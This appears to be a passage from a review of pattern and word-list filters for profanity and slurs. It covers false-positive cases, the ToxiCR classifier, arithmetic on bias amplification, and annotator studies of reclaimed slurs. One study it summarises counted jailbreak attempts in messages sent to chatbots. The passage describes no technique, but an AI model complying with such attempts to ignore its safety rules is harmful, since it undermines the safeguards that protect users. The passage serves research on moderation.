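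Approximate matching without human review produced a false positive in a different part of the service. Muffett's *Unacceptable slur in record* describes a blog post about digital identity that Bluesky rejected. By deleting one word at a time, Muffett found that the supposed slur was "FAQ". Bluesky's public code contained a pattern for a three-letter slur against gay men that allowed look-alikes for its letters, and this pattern matches "FAQ" if "q" can stand for "g".

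Lemmy, open-source software for discussion sites, also came with a slur filter whose regex anyone could read. Its developers included slurs but no simple swear words. They credited the filter with keeping many bigots away, though they gave no figures. They acknowledged that they had designed it for American English and it could flag harmless words in other languages and dialects. They later made the filter optional, so each site's operator now decides whether to use it and which words it covers.

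On sites that use the filter, Lemmy publishes the post but replaces the matched word with "removed". One user who had written "bitch" as a verb noticed the change only when rereading the post, and complained that the sentence no longer made sense. The case also shows how hard it is to keep ordinary swear words off a slur list.

Some filters add up several matches before blocking a submission. The video software project FFmpeg publishes the patterns it uses to protect its wiki from spam. One of them is `customer.?support`, where `.?` allows any single character or none, so it matches "customer support", "customer-support" and "customersupport". Each match lowers a submission's score, and the filter rejects the submission only if the total is too low. A harmless page that mentions customer support can therefore be accepted despite one match.

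**Rewriting** can be visible to readers or hidden from them. Visible rewriting has long caused errors. A filter that replaced "ass" with "butt" turned "classic" into "clbuttic". Coding Horror's *Obscenity Filters* describes a similar error from 2001, when Yahoo tried to disable malicious code in e-mails by changing certain strings. Yahoo ignored word boundaries, so replacing "eval" with "review" turned "medieval" into "medireview".

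Filters that rewrite the text users see can also create new disguised words. Documentation reproduced by Context7 shows that the open-source filter `obscenity` can mask "fuck" as `f**k`. If someone copies the masked sentence to another site, a pattern there may flag the spelling that the first filter produced.

Hidden rewriting changes only the copy of the text that a classifier processes. Restoring "d4mn" to "damn" helps because "damn" appears often in the classifier's training data. The classifier then uses the restored word and the rest of the sentence to judge whether the comment is abusive. But a wrong match adds a swear word that the writer never used, and because that word appears only in the classifier's copy, the mistake is harder to notice than a wrongly blocked message.

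**Counting** leaves the text unchanged and gives the classifier the number of matches as an extra input. The classifier learns from labelled examples how much weight to give that count, which can be little if the training data contain plenty of friendly swearing labelled as harmless. Zhuo and colleagues describe a version that divides the count by the length of the comment, so that one swear word matters less in a long text.

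### ToxiCR: rewriting and counting in practice

ToxiCR is a toxicity classifier for code reviews, in which programmers comment on each other's proposed changes. It offers both hidden rewriting and counting, so it is the closest thing in the review's field to a test of pattern features. In *Automated Identification of Toxic Code Reviews Using ToxiCR*, Sarker, Turzo and colleagues (2023) trained it on 19,651 comments from the large open-source projects Android, Chromium OS, LibreOffice and OpenStack.

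Less than 1% of a random sample of code review comments would have been toxic, so the researchers used Perspective API to find likely candidates, then labelled every comment by hand. The resulting dataset was 19.1% toxic. Zhuo and colleagues give the share as 4.4%, but that figure applies only to the comments that Perspective scored below 0.5.

Before classification, every comment goes through five mandatory steps:

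1. Remove web links.
2. Expand contractions, so that "shouldn't" becomes "should not".
3. Remove special symbols.
4. Shorten repeated letters, so that "duumbbbb" becomes "dumb".
5. Find disguised forms and abbreviations of 85 common profane words and replace them with the plain spelling.

Three further steps are optional. One counts how often the 85 profane words occur. Another removes programming keywords such as "while" and "catch". The last gets around the problem with word boundaries by splitting joined names, so that "isCrap" becomes "is Crap".

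The published results don't show whether the rewriting helped by itself. Sarker and colleagues tested every combination of the three optional steps, but the rewriting was among the five mandatory steps, which they only switched off as a group. Adding those five steps to a neural network called DPCNN raised its recall from 76% to 84.5%. Its false positive rate, calculated from their results for harmless comments, fell from about 5% to 3.3%.

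This is mild evidence against the first part of the bias claim, that patterns increase false flags, because a package that included disguise patterns produced fewer of them. But the improvement could have come from any of the other four steps, and the patterns could even have added a few false flags.

The evidence on whether the count helped is better. For two of the ten models, the best version used the count and no other optional step, so the count's effect is easy to isolate.

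| Model | Recall without count | Recall with count | False positive rate without count | False positive rate with count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 81.0% | 84.5% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| DPCNN | 84.5% | 84.6% | 3.3% | 2.7% |

A random forest combines the votes of many simple decision trees. On the full dataset, its gain in recall means it catches about 130 more toxic comments, but it also raises roughly 16 more false flags. The version tested here ignores any word that appears in fewer than 20 comments, so the count may have helped by capturing rare swear words that the model would otherwise have discarded.

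The count made less difference to the neural networks, and most of their gains from the optional steps were too small to rule out chance. The best model overall was based on BERT and didn't use the count. It had an F1 of 88.9, with recall of 87% and a false positive rate of 2.4%.

The labelling rules favour any feature that looks for swearing. Sarker and colleagues labelled every comment containing profanity as toxic, including "fuck! Consider it done!", because they considered swearing unhealthy in a professional setting. Google's guidelines, which they had used as a starting point, were more lenient towards friendly swearing. Flagging a cheerful swear word counts as a success under ToxiCR's rule, but on a site that allows friendly swearing, some of those 130 extra catches would be false flags.

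The researchers also sorted the BERT model's 373 false positives by cause. About 45% were general misunderstandings, such as flagging "a messed up rebase", and 40% involved technical uses of words such as "die" and "kill". Another 13% came from programmers insulting themselves, as in "stupid me".

About 2% of the false flags, or some seven comments, involved an abbreviation with an innocent meaning. For example, WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari browser, uses "WTF" as a name in its code. The pattern step expands abbreviations of swear words, so it may have caused these errors. Most false flags were unrelated to disguised spelling.

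ToxiCR's results are about profanity and don't measure the effect on targeted groups. The dataset contained few attacks on people's identity, and the model missed most of them. A pattern for slurs could behave quite differently from one for profanity.

### ToxiCR on GitHub, and its successor

Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025), in *The Landscape of Toxicity*, ran the best configuration of ToxiCR on 101.5 million comments from 2,828 GitHub projects. According to the instructions in *ToxiCR* (Sarker and Bosu, 2022), this configuration is the BERT model with keyword removal and without the profanity count. It still includes the mandatory step that rewrites disguised words.

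ToxiCR flagged about 756,000 comments, or 0.74%. The researchers checked a random 600 of them by hand and judged 532 toxic, a precision of nearly 89%. If the sample is typical, about 86,000 of the flagged comments were harmless. That is less than 0.1% of all harmless comments, compared with a false positive rate of 2.4% on ToxiCR's own dataset.

The difference probably comes from how the researchers built that dataset. They deliberately included thousands of comments that Perspective scored as likely to be toxic, and many of these were harmless but hard to classify. Most ordinary GitHub comments are much easier, so a false positive rate measured on difficult examples can be much higher than the rate in everyday use.

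To estimate recall, the researchers relabelled 896 sentences that an earlier study had marked as uncivil, all from GitHub discussions that project owners had locked. ToxiCR found 87% of the toxic ones. Locked discussions tend to be openly hostile, so recall on ordinary comments may differ. The precision estimate also depends on the rule that all profanity is toxic. Profanity was the most common kind of toxicity in the sample, and the researchers note that many gaming projects don't consider it offensive.

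The sample contained 68 false flags, which is enough for an overall estimate but too few to compare false positive rates between groups of users with any confidence.

Two of the same researchers helped build ToxiShield, a browser extension that warns programmers about toxic comments and suggests more polite wording. In *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews*, Anindya, Biswas and colleagues (2026) describe its filter as a BERT model trained on 38,761 comments, with 98% precision and 96% recall. They mention no patterns for disguised words and no profanity count.

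ToxiShield's F1 of 97 is well above ToxiCR's 88.9, but the two tools were tested on different data, so the comparison can't show whether patterns have become unnecessary. ToxiShield's description mentions no pattern step, yet the tool still flagged a harmless suggestion to call a variable `is_disgusting_for`, just because the name contained "disgusting". Its remaining errors also included problems with how the model splits text into tokens, the same weakness that lets disguised words evade detection.

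### Published word and pattern lists

Many operators start with a word list that someone else made. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, keeps an index of such lists, including Bluesky's slur list and the picture agency Shutterstock's published collection of "dirty" and "naughty" words in more than 25 languages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* examined the effects of the Shutterstock collection.

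IFTAS warns that such lists can flag innocent words, reclaimed slurs and people's accounts of abuse they have suffered. It suggests that apps could use the lists to send posts to human reviewers as well as to restrict posts.

Lists also need upkeep. *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*, by Facebook and Instagram owner Meta, describes separate slur lists for different regions. Staff must collect and assess at least 50 posts containing a term before adding it to a list. This gives them a chance to notice harmless uses, but it means a new disguise has to become fairly common before it can be listed. Meta also studies how people use words on its platforms, which can reveal new variants of known slurs.

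A detector that uses a word list is more precise if it also checks whom the words are aimed at. GATE, a text-analysis project at the University of Sheffield, combines lists of slurs, offensive words and sensitive terms with rules for determining whether a tweet is abusive and whether the abuse is aimed at the tweet's recipient.

In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) took a similar approach to abuse of chatbots, using regexes to search about 1.5 million messages that people had sent to 25 language models in 2023. They wrote 7 to 16 patterns for each of eight categories. Many insult patterns require a phrase aimed at the chatbot, such as "you are useless", but a few match single words. For example, `\bidiot\b` catches "idiot" but misses "id1ot" and "idiots".

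The profanity patterns allow repeated letters and common endings, which can cause additional errors. The pattern `\bcrap(py|s)?\b` matches "crap", "crappy" and "craps", so it would flag a question about the rules of craps, the dice game.

Long messages often contain pasted text that the user didn't write. For messages over 800 characters, Zeng and colleagues therefore accepted most kinds of match only in the first 400 or last 200 characters. This rule removed 21.5% to 24.9% of the flags for profanity, insults, threats and sexual demands.

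Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, then judged a sample of the flagged messages. It accepted a flag only if the user was speaking for themselves and directing the hostile language at the chatbot. Quotations, fiction, code and translation requests counted as false flags. The table shows six of the eight categories. A "jailbreak" is an attempt to get a model to ignore its safety rules.

| Category | Flags judged correct | Precision |
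|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 61 of 74 | 82.4% |
| Threats | 36 of 73 | 49.3% |
| Insults | 21 of 70 | 30.0% |
| Aggressive demands | 13 of 79 | 16.5% |
| Profanity | 9 of 78 | 11.5% |
| Hatred of a group | 1 of 76 | 1.3% |

One of the researchers labelled some of the same messages without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with it on 90.9% of those flagged for profanity. The profanity score is low mostly because the test was strict. A user who asks for a story full of swearing hasn't insulted the chatbot, so the match counts as an error even though the pattern found a real swear word. Under ToxiCR's rule, nearly every correctly spotted swear word would count as a success, so the same pattern could score very high in one study and very low in the other.

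The patterns for hatred of a group are more seriously flawed because they can match harmless text. One matches phrases such as "all ...s should" when a word such as "die" or "burn" follows within 80 characters. It would match "All candles should stand where they can burn safely". Another matches the phrase "white supremacy", so it would flag a student's question about the history of racism if the question used that phrase.

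A third pattern lists six slurs, each with `[*]` in place of a letter. In a regex, `[*]` matches only an asterisk. If this is the pattern the researchers ran, it caught only slurs that users had masked and missed every slur spelled out in full. The researchers may have added the asterisks for publication, but they say they printed every pattern verbatim.

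## Why extra false flags can fall on one group

False flags from a loose pattern for "damn" affect people more or less at random, including anyone who gives an address in Amsterdam. But when a loose pattern for a slur matches harmless texts, they are often about the group that the slur insults. This can happen because people mostly use or discuss a slur when talking about its target, or because the slur is a shortened form of the group's ordinary name.

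### What is on a slur list

Every slur insults a particular group, so a list of slurs also shows which groups are targeted. *Explain the Flag* makes this explicit by assigning each term to one or more of twelve categories, such as religion, disability and occupation.

Some lists also mix slurs with ordinary names for groups. *Analyzing the Targets of Hate in Online Social Media* (2016) gives "chinese people", "indian people" and a slur for Pakistanis as examples of ethnic targets. The lists in *HateXScore* (2026) put "african american" next to the N-word, and "wheelchair user" and "cancer patient" next to an insult for people with intellectual disabilities. These lists are meant to identify whom hate speech is about. If a developer reused the *HateXScore* lists to block messages, the filter would reject messages from people who describe themselves as a "cancer patient".

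Ordinary names for groups can also get onto a word list if a developer builds it from the words most typical of hateful texts. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) extracted such words and found that most were identity terms. Many were derogatory, but the top terms for race and ethnicity also included "black", "asian" and "africa", and those for religion included "church".

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured how the choice of word list changes who is affected by filtering. They took five samples of web pages, each with about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people, and looked up each person's gender and origin. They applied two word lists that developers use to clean training data. One was the Shutterstock list, whose most frequent matches were sexual words. The other, a list of slurs from the database Hatebase, had been refined by other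 researchers using posts labelled for hate speech.

| People mentioned | Mentions removed by the sexual-word list | Mentions removed by the slur list |
|---|---|---|
| Western men | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Post-colonial men | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Western women | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| Post-colonial women | 3.0% | 0.9% |

"Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western ones, such as African Americans. The slur list removed more mentions of them than of Western people of the same gender, while the sexual-word list removed more mentions of Western people. The slur list's five most frequent matches included "slave", "blacks", "married to" and "of white", so much of what it removed may have been harmless. Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't check each removed sentence, so their figures are removal rates, not false positive rates.

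A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), also found that the two lists affect different groups. It examined web sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Among these, the sexual-word list accounted for 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender (non-transgender) people. The slur list accounted for 3.5% and 5.7%, respectively, a difference the researchers attribute to its lack of words about transgender people.

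However, part of the reversal may come from how the shares are calculated. When the sexual-word list flags more sentences about transgender people, the total used to calculate the slur list's share grows, so that share shrinks. The audit also left out sentences that no filter had flagged, so its percentages don't show how often either list would flag an ordinary sentence about these groups.

Two linguistics students read 500 sentences from the audit and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the share may be lower among all flagged sentences.

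### Slurs that resemble ordinary names

Some slurs are the first few letters of a group's name. One for Pakistanis is the first four letters of "Pakistani", and one for Japanese people is the first three letters of "Japanese". A pattern without a word boundary at the end matches the name as well as the slur, so it flags every mention of Pakistan or Japan.

A word boundary fixes this error, but loosening the pattern in other ways can cause new ones. A detector that accepts any word within one edit of the slur for Pakistanis would flag "Pak", as in "Indo-Pak relations".

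Allowing for repeated letters can be worse. The N-word differs from "Niger", the name of a West African country, only by a doubled letter. If a program shortens repeated letters in both messages and its word list, the two become identical. Requiring whole-word matches doesn't help, because "Niger" is a whole word. Without that requirement, the program would also flag "Nigeria" and "Nigerian". People from these countries are more likely than others to name them in a profile or an introduction, so they would receive a large share of the false flags.

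Some collisions affect people outside the group that a word refers to. In 2008 the website OneNewsNow, which automatically replaced "gay" with "homosexual", published a story that called the sprinter Tyson Gay "Tyson Homosexual". In 2010 Microsoft suspended a player from Xbox Live for several days because his profile gave his home town as Fort Gay, West Virginia. He missed a tournament, and Microsoft lifted the suspension only after the mayor appealed and the press covered the story. Errors like these affect people because of their surname or home town, so they add little to the gap in false flags between gay people and everyone else.

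Conversely, a filter that isn't designed to catch slurs can still burden one group by flagging its names, language or abbreviations. In 2008 the telephone company Verizon refused Herman Libshitz an e-mail address because his surname, a form of a common Jewish one, contains a swear word. In 2003 a new spam filter at the British House of Commons blocked e-mails in Welsh because it didn't recognise the language. Facebook's filters against child sexual abuse material treated "CP" as an abbreviation for child pornography, and the page of CP Teens UK, a charity for young people with cerebral palsy, was offline for a year.

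### TikTok and the word "Black"

In July 2021 the comedian Ziggi Tyler tried to edit a profile on TikTok's Creator Marketplace, a service then in testing that connected popular video makers with sponsors. The site rejected "Black Lives Matter", "Black success" and "I am a Black man" as inappropriate, but accepted "white success" and "supporting white supremacy". According to TheGrio's *TikTok algorithm stops user from posting about BLM in viral video* (2021), it also accepted "I am a neo nazi".

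TikTok told Gizmodo that its software looked for "die" together with "black". Tyler's profile also included the word "audience", which contains "die". TikTok said the rule would also have flagged "ingredients for blackberry pies", where "ingredients" contains "die". The company apologised and blamed a setting that flagged phrases "without respect to word order". It said it had fixed the error, and temporarily stopped all creators from changing their profiles.

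If the rule had required "black" and "die" to be whole words, it would not have flagged "videos for a Black audience" or the blackberry pies, whatever the word order. Correcting the order alone wouldn't have been enough, because requiring "black" first would still have flagged the "Black audience" phrase, and requiring "die" first would still have flagged the pies.

The missing word boundaries don't explain why the errors fell on Black creators. Tyler also tried "Asian lives matter", "Latino lives matter" and "Arab lives matter", and the site accepted all three. If "audience" was still in the profile during those tests, the software must have paired "die" with "black" but not with the other groups' names. Tyler also reported trouble with "African American", which doesn't contain "black", so the list probably had more entries than TikTok mentioned.

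Jezebel described the case as anti-Black racism in TikTok's hate speech detection. Tyler held the company responsible for the software's decisions, saying "somebody had to program that algorithm" (The Independent, *TikTok’s algorithm misreads creator’s pro-Black profile as a threat*). A rule that pairs "black" with "die" was presumably meant to catch threats against Black people, so a rule intended to protect a group can still wrongly flag text that supports it.

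The rule matched too broadly, as a pattern without word boundaries does, although it wasn't designed to find disguised words. The reports don't give the number of profiles affected, so the case shows how errors can concentrate on one group but not how often this happens.

### When a pattern amplifies bias

Whether an added pattern amplifies bias depends on how often it matches each group's harmless texts and on how biased the classifier already is.

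Suppose a classifier's false positive rate is *f*. It therefore passes a share 1 − *f* of harmless texts. The developer adds a pattern that blocks any text it matches, and it matches a share *m* of the harmless texts that the classifier had passed. The new false positive rate is:

*f* + (1 − *f*)*m*

Dividing this by *f* gives the factor by which the rate has grown, 1 + *m*(1 − *f*)/*f*. The ratio of the targeted group's rate to everyone else's therefore rises only if *m*(1 − *f*)/*f* is larger for the group than for everyone else.

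In an invented set of 90,000 harmless texts, 10,000 are about the targeted group. The classifier wrongly flags 4% of the texts about the group and 2% of the others. Among the texts the classifier passes, a slur pattern matches 3% of those about the group and 0.1% of the others. By comparison, a profanity pattern matches 1% of each.

| False flags | Texts about the group | Other texts | Ratio of the rates |
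|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 400 (4.0%) | 1,600 (2.0%) | 2.0 |
| With the slur pattern | 688 (6.9%) | 1,678 (2.1%) | 3.3 |
| With the profanity pattern | 496 (5.0%) | 2,384 (3.0%) | 1.7 |

The slur pattern adds 366 false flags. About 79% of them fall on texts about the group, which make up only a ninth of the harmless texts. The profanity pattern adds more than twice as many false flags, but the ratio falls because the extra flags are spread evenly.

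The condition can also be stated as odds. Before the developer adds a pattern, the odds of a false flag are 1 to 24 for a text about the group and 1 to 49 for any other text, so the group's odds are about 2.04 times as high. A new pattern amplifies the bias only if it matches the group's remaining harmless texts more than about 2.04 times as often as the other remaining harmless texts.

This makes the ratio a poor measure on its own when a filter is already very biased. The invented filter in the first section wrongly flagged 12% of harmless messages from the group and 1.4% of the rest, a ratio of 8.5. If a pattern matched 5% of the group's remaining harmless messages and 1% of everyone else's, the group's false positive rate would rise to 16.4%, but the ratio would fall to 6.8. Under the definition used here, that pattern would not amplify bias, even though it would leave the group worse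 off.

The slur pattern in the example is 30 times as likely to match a harmless text about the group as any other harmless text. The difference may be much smaller for real slur lists. The list that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested removed 0.9% of mentions of post-colonial women and 0.4% of mentions of Western men. With those match rates, the ratio in the example would rise only from 2.0 to 2.03. But these groups are very broad, and a slur for one nationality is likely to be far more concentrated in texts about that nationality.

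Developers also need to count only the matches that the classifier hadn't already flagged. Suppose the slur pattern matches 300 of the 10,000 harmless texts about the group, but the classifier had already flagged 250 of them. The pattern adds only 50 false flags, and the ratio rises to 2.1 instead of 3.3. A pattern can produce many false flags when tested alone but add few in practice, particularly if the classifier already flags most texts that contain slurs.

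### If the pattern only informs the classifier

The formula changes if the pattern restores a disguised word before the classifier runs, instead of blocking the text. Let *r* be the share of newly matched harmless texts that the classifier flags after the word is restored. The new false positive rate is then *f* + (1 − *f*)*mr*, minus the share of harmless texts whose earlier false flags are removed by the rewriting.

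In the example, if the classifier flags a tenth of the rewritten texts in both groups and the rewriting removes no earlier flags, the ratio rises from 2.0 to 2.1. If it flags half of the rewritten texts about the group but still a tenth of the other rewritten texts, the ratio reaches 2.7. The pattern and its matches are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the classifier responds to the restored word.

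A classifier can flag a sentence even when the restored word isn't a slur. *Unveiling Identity Biases in Toxicity Detection* (Van Dorpe, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested a classifier for video game chat on invented lines containing terms such as "muslim", "black" and "trans", and only 48% to 61% of its flags were correct. Restoring "bl4ck" to "black" could cause a false flag in a classifier like this. A wrong match would be worse. If the program rewrote "Niger" as the N-word, the classifier would judge a sentence about West Africa as though it contained a slur.

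Rewriting can also remove false flags. If unusual spelling makes a classifier flag more harmless text, as Wang and colleagues found with Chinese, restoring the usual spelling of a harmless word could prevent the flag. This would most help people whose harmless messages contain the most unusual spellings, and they may well belong to a targeted group.

If the classifier receives a count of matches, and nearly every training example with a slur is labelled hateful, it learns to treat a slur match as strong evidence of hate and wrongly flags more harmless texts about the group that contain a match. Combining slurs and profanity in one count could hide this problem. Profanity is much more common, so the classifier would mostly learn the count's weight from words like "damn" and apply the same weight to slurs. Separate counts would let the developer see how much each one affects the classifier's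 decision.

### When flagged texts become training data

A filter's mistakes can affect later models if a developer treats its flags as correct labels. Suppose we add 1,000 attacks on the group to the invented texts. The classifier catches 700 of them, and the slur pattern catches another 60. The developer then trains a new classifier on the filter's output, using every flagged text as an example of abuse.

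Without the pattern, 1,100 texts about the group are labeled "abusive", and 36% of them are harmless. With the pattern, the number rises to 1,448, and 48% are harmless. The new classifier's training data therefore links the group's name more strongly to abuse. If the classifier picks up that link, it will wrongly flag harmless texts that contain no slur, and the next model could repeat the error if it is trained on those flags.

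Human labelling can break this cycle. In ToxiCR's training data, for example, Perspective's scores influenced which comments people saw, but not the labels.

Developers can also cause harm by deleting flagged texts from training data. The word list studied in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* removed pages on medicine, law, religion and infant care. When the researchers sorted 100,000 removed pages by topic, only 31% were in groups with largely sexual content. Of the pages that remained in the collection, 97.8% were in White-aligned English and 0.07% in African American English. The researchers expected models trained on the collection to do worse on texts by and about minorities, but didn't test this.

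They did find one direct effect on a later system, Google's language model T5. Its developers built its tokeniser from the filtered pages, which had hardly any examples of the word "sex", so the tokeniser split the word into "s" and "ex". Filtering can thus cause a tokeniser to break an ordinary word into the kind of fragments that a disguised spelling produces.

Stranisci and colleagues describe groups as disadvantaged twice, first when filters remove texts that mention them from training data and again when deployed safety models flag such texts. Their audit shows similar biases at both stages, but it doesn't show that the first caused the second. The safety models may have learned the same associations from other data. Stranisci and colleagues also cite work by Albert Xu and others, which found that removing texts with identity terms can make a model perform worse for the people those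 terms refer to. That finding measures the effect of deleting text, so it doesn't show what happens when a filter's flags are used as labels.

To measure the effect of reused labels, researchers could train two classifiers on the same texts, one with labels from people and one with labels from the filter. They would compare the false positive rates for each group, and repeat the process to see whether the gap grows. None of these studies included that experiment, so they don't establish how large the effect is or whether it compounds.

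### The attacks that the pattern catches

A slur pattern's benefits and harms fall mostly on the same group. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* found that identity terms, many of them derogatory, dominate the vocabulary of hate speech, so a pattern for disguised slurs is likely to catch attacks that a classifier misses. Removing the pattern to reduce false flags would let some of those attacks through.

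In the invented example, the pattern catches 60 more attacks and wrongly flags 366 more harmless texts, or about six for every extra attack caught. This ratio depends heavily on how much abuse the group receives. If there were 10,000 attacks and the pattern performed equally well, it would catch 600 more attacks and still wrongly flag 366 more harmless texts. The pattern could therefore be worth using during an organised harassment campaign even if it does more harm than good in an ordinary discussion.

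The two kinds of error also have different consequences. Blocking a harmless post keeps its author from reaching readers, while a missed attack may reach many members of the group. If a match only sends the message to a moderator, a false flag may just delay the post briefly. Whether the pattern is worthwhile therefore depends on a judgment about these consequences as well as on the number of extra attacks it catches.

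Some attacks contain no slur for a pattern to match. The most typical words in hate speech against Jews include "oven" and "gas", and those in hate speech against Muslims and Arabs include "terrorist" and "bomb". Adding these words to a detector's list would catch more attacks, but it would also flag news reports and texts about kitchen appliances or Holocaust history. The false flags on news and history would again fall largely on texts about the targeted groups.

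Developers can more easily justify removing false matches on names. Flagging "Pakistan" or "Japan" adds almost no protection, because those spellings are rarely disguised slurs. Exempting them reduces the burden on the people who use them, and the filter still catches nearly all the attacks the pattern was meant to find.

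## Reclaimed, quoted and self-censored words

Word boundaries can stop a pattern from matching part of "Pakistan" as a slur, but they don't help when the pattern matches a real slur in a message that attacks nobody. The writer may have reclaimed the slur or may be quoting abuse they received. People who answer hateful remarks, a practice called counterspeech, often repeat them. Others discuss a word's history or ask what it means.

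Linguists distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "You idiot" uses the insult, while "he called me an idiot" only mentions it. Reclaimed slurs are harder to tell from attacks because both use the word. A regex for a given word matches it in all of these cases, and a looser regex also matches its disguised spellings.

### How members of a group judge reclaimed slurs

If members of a targeted group agreed on which uses were harmless, developers could train a filter on their judgments. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) measured how much group members agree about uses of the N-word, the F-word (here a slur for gay men) and the B-word (an insult for women). The researchers chose 100 texts for each word from about 12,000 tweets they had gathered and from existing hate speech datasets.

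The study recruited 21 annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, networks for people who work on AI. Each annotator belonged to a community that has reclaimed the word they were judging. For each text, annotators marked whether the word was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and in what context it appeared. They also answered whether a moderation system should report the text as hate speech, once assuming the author belonged to the group and once assuming the author didn't. Seven annotators also gave interviews.

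The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.80. The last two rows pool all the annotators' answers.

| | N-word | F-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Interviews | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Agreement on whether the use is derogatory | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Agreement on the kind of reclaimed use, if any | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
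| Agreement on reporting a group member's text | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Agreement on reporting an outsider's text | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Answers in favour of reporting a group member's text | 24% | 29% | 41% |
| Answers in favour of reporting an outsider's text | 54% | 56% | 56% |

Annotators could label a reclaimed use as expressing either pride or camaraderie. When Chance and colleagues merged the two labels, agreement on the N-word was still no better than random guessing would produce.

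Support for reporting a text depended heavily on who annotators assumed had written it. For the N-word, it fell from 54% to 24% when they supposed that the author of the same texts was Black. A filter that receives only the text can't make this distinction. Exempting everything that members of the targeted group write wouldn't satisfy everyone, since a sizeable minority of answers favoured reporting even those texts.

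Chance and colleagues trained a model on the annotators' answers to find out what predicted whether they wanted to report a text. The model relied most often on the author's assumed group, whether the annotator found the text derogatory, and whether the author had aimed the slur at themselves. The author's group ranks high partly because each text appeared twice in the data with only that detail changed.

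Chance and colleagues also found that annotators more often changed their answer depending on who wrote the text when they thought the word expressed pride and, for the N-word, when the text quoted someone. The researchers caution that the data for each slur were too limited for statistically significant results.

The interviews suggest some reasons for the disagreement. One trans interviewee didn't reclaim the F-word because they saw it as a word cisgender gay men had reclaimed. Those who discussed the B-word contrasted its casual use in the United States with more openly misogynistic use elsewhere. Annotators could also interpret the same text differently. One took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to the singer Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

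The study can't show how common each view is, because its annotators were few and came from a specialised field. Some of the disagreement also arose because annotators struggled to imagine certain texts as reclaimed. Clearer questions might have raised the agreement scores, but they wouldn't remove differences that come from people's histories with a word.

This also makes bias amplification harder to test. To measure a false positive rate, researchers need someone to decide which texts are harmless, and for reclaimed slurs the same filter can have quite different rates depending on whom they ask. If a developer trains a filter on the majority's answers, its decisions will contradict the judgment of many members of the group it is supposed to protect.

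### How automated tools judge the same texts

For each text, Chance and colleagues measured the gap between Perspective API's score for attacks on identity and the share of annotators who wanted to report the text.

| Average gap | N-word | F-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the author belongs to the group | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| If the author is an outsider | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

For the N-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to annotators' judgments of outsiders' use than to their judgments of Black authors' use. No text containing the word scored below 0.40. The gaps are approximate because the comparison assumes that Perspective's scores are well-calibrated probabilities, which may not be true for these texts.

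Some of the largest gaps involved texts that a pattern would also match. In one, the writer joked about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, using a British slang term that is also a slur. Another paraphrased a song lyric. In a third, the writer objected to being called the N-word.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight newer systems, most from around 2024, on the same 300 texts. Four were general-purpose language models, such as GPT-4o, and four were moderation tools. The annotators' majority view counted as the correct label, and it classed about 59% of the texts as reclaimed. A program that called every text reclaimed would therefore be right about 59% of the time. Only two set-ups did better, both OpenAI models that were also given definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

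One moderation tool, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed text as harmful. Its developers designed it mainly for requests to chatbots, so this result is weak evidence of how well it does that job.

The systems agreed least with the annotators' majority on the N-word, where nearly every system did worse than chance. But the annotators had agreed with each other no better than chance on whether those uses were reclaimed. With only six annotators, a different panel might have produced different majorities, so no system could be expected to match this one closely.

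Adding definitions brought four systems closer to the majority view and moved two further away. For the general-purpose models, the prompt with definitions also included an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the group. The annotators had received the same instruction, but the shorter prompt lacked it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from information about the author, which a real filter usually lacks.

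For the tool ShieldGemma, the researchers added a sentence saying that reclaimed language doesn't violate the policy. This lowered the tool's average score by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. With this change, the tool would flag fewer harmless posts but might miss more attacks.

### HateCheck: clear cases of harmless use

Researchers can also test filters on sentences whose meaning is clear. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short English texts for the 29 tests in *HateCheck*. They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. One interviewee complained that "people will be quoting someone, calling that person out", and the system will flag them.

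The tests for harmless text include reclaimed slurs and harmless homonyms of slurs, as in "I had this queer feeling we were being watched". Others cover counterspeech that quotes or refers to hate, as in "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting". Separate tests use hateful sentences with altered spelling.

The table gives error rates for Perspective in December 2020 and for two language models in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), which averaged each model's results over several definitions of hate speech. Errors are false flags in the first five rows and missed attacks in the last two.

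| Test | Texts | Perspective | Flan-T5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | 72% | 48% | 71% |
| Harmless homonyms | 30 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Counterspeech quoting hate | 173 | 84% | 85% | 94% |
| Counterspeech referring to hate | 141 | 82% | 69% | 80% |
| Harmless profanity | 100 | 2% | 26% | 6% |
| Hate with spaces between letters | 173 | 26% | 25% | 8% |
| Hate with look-alike characters | 173 | 32% | 22% | 6% |

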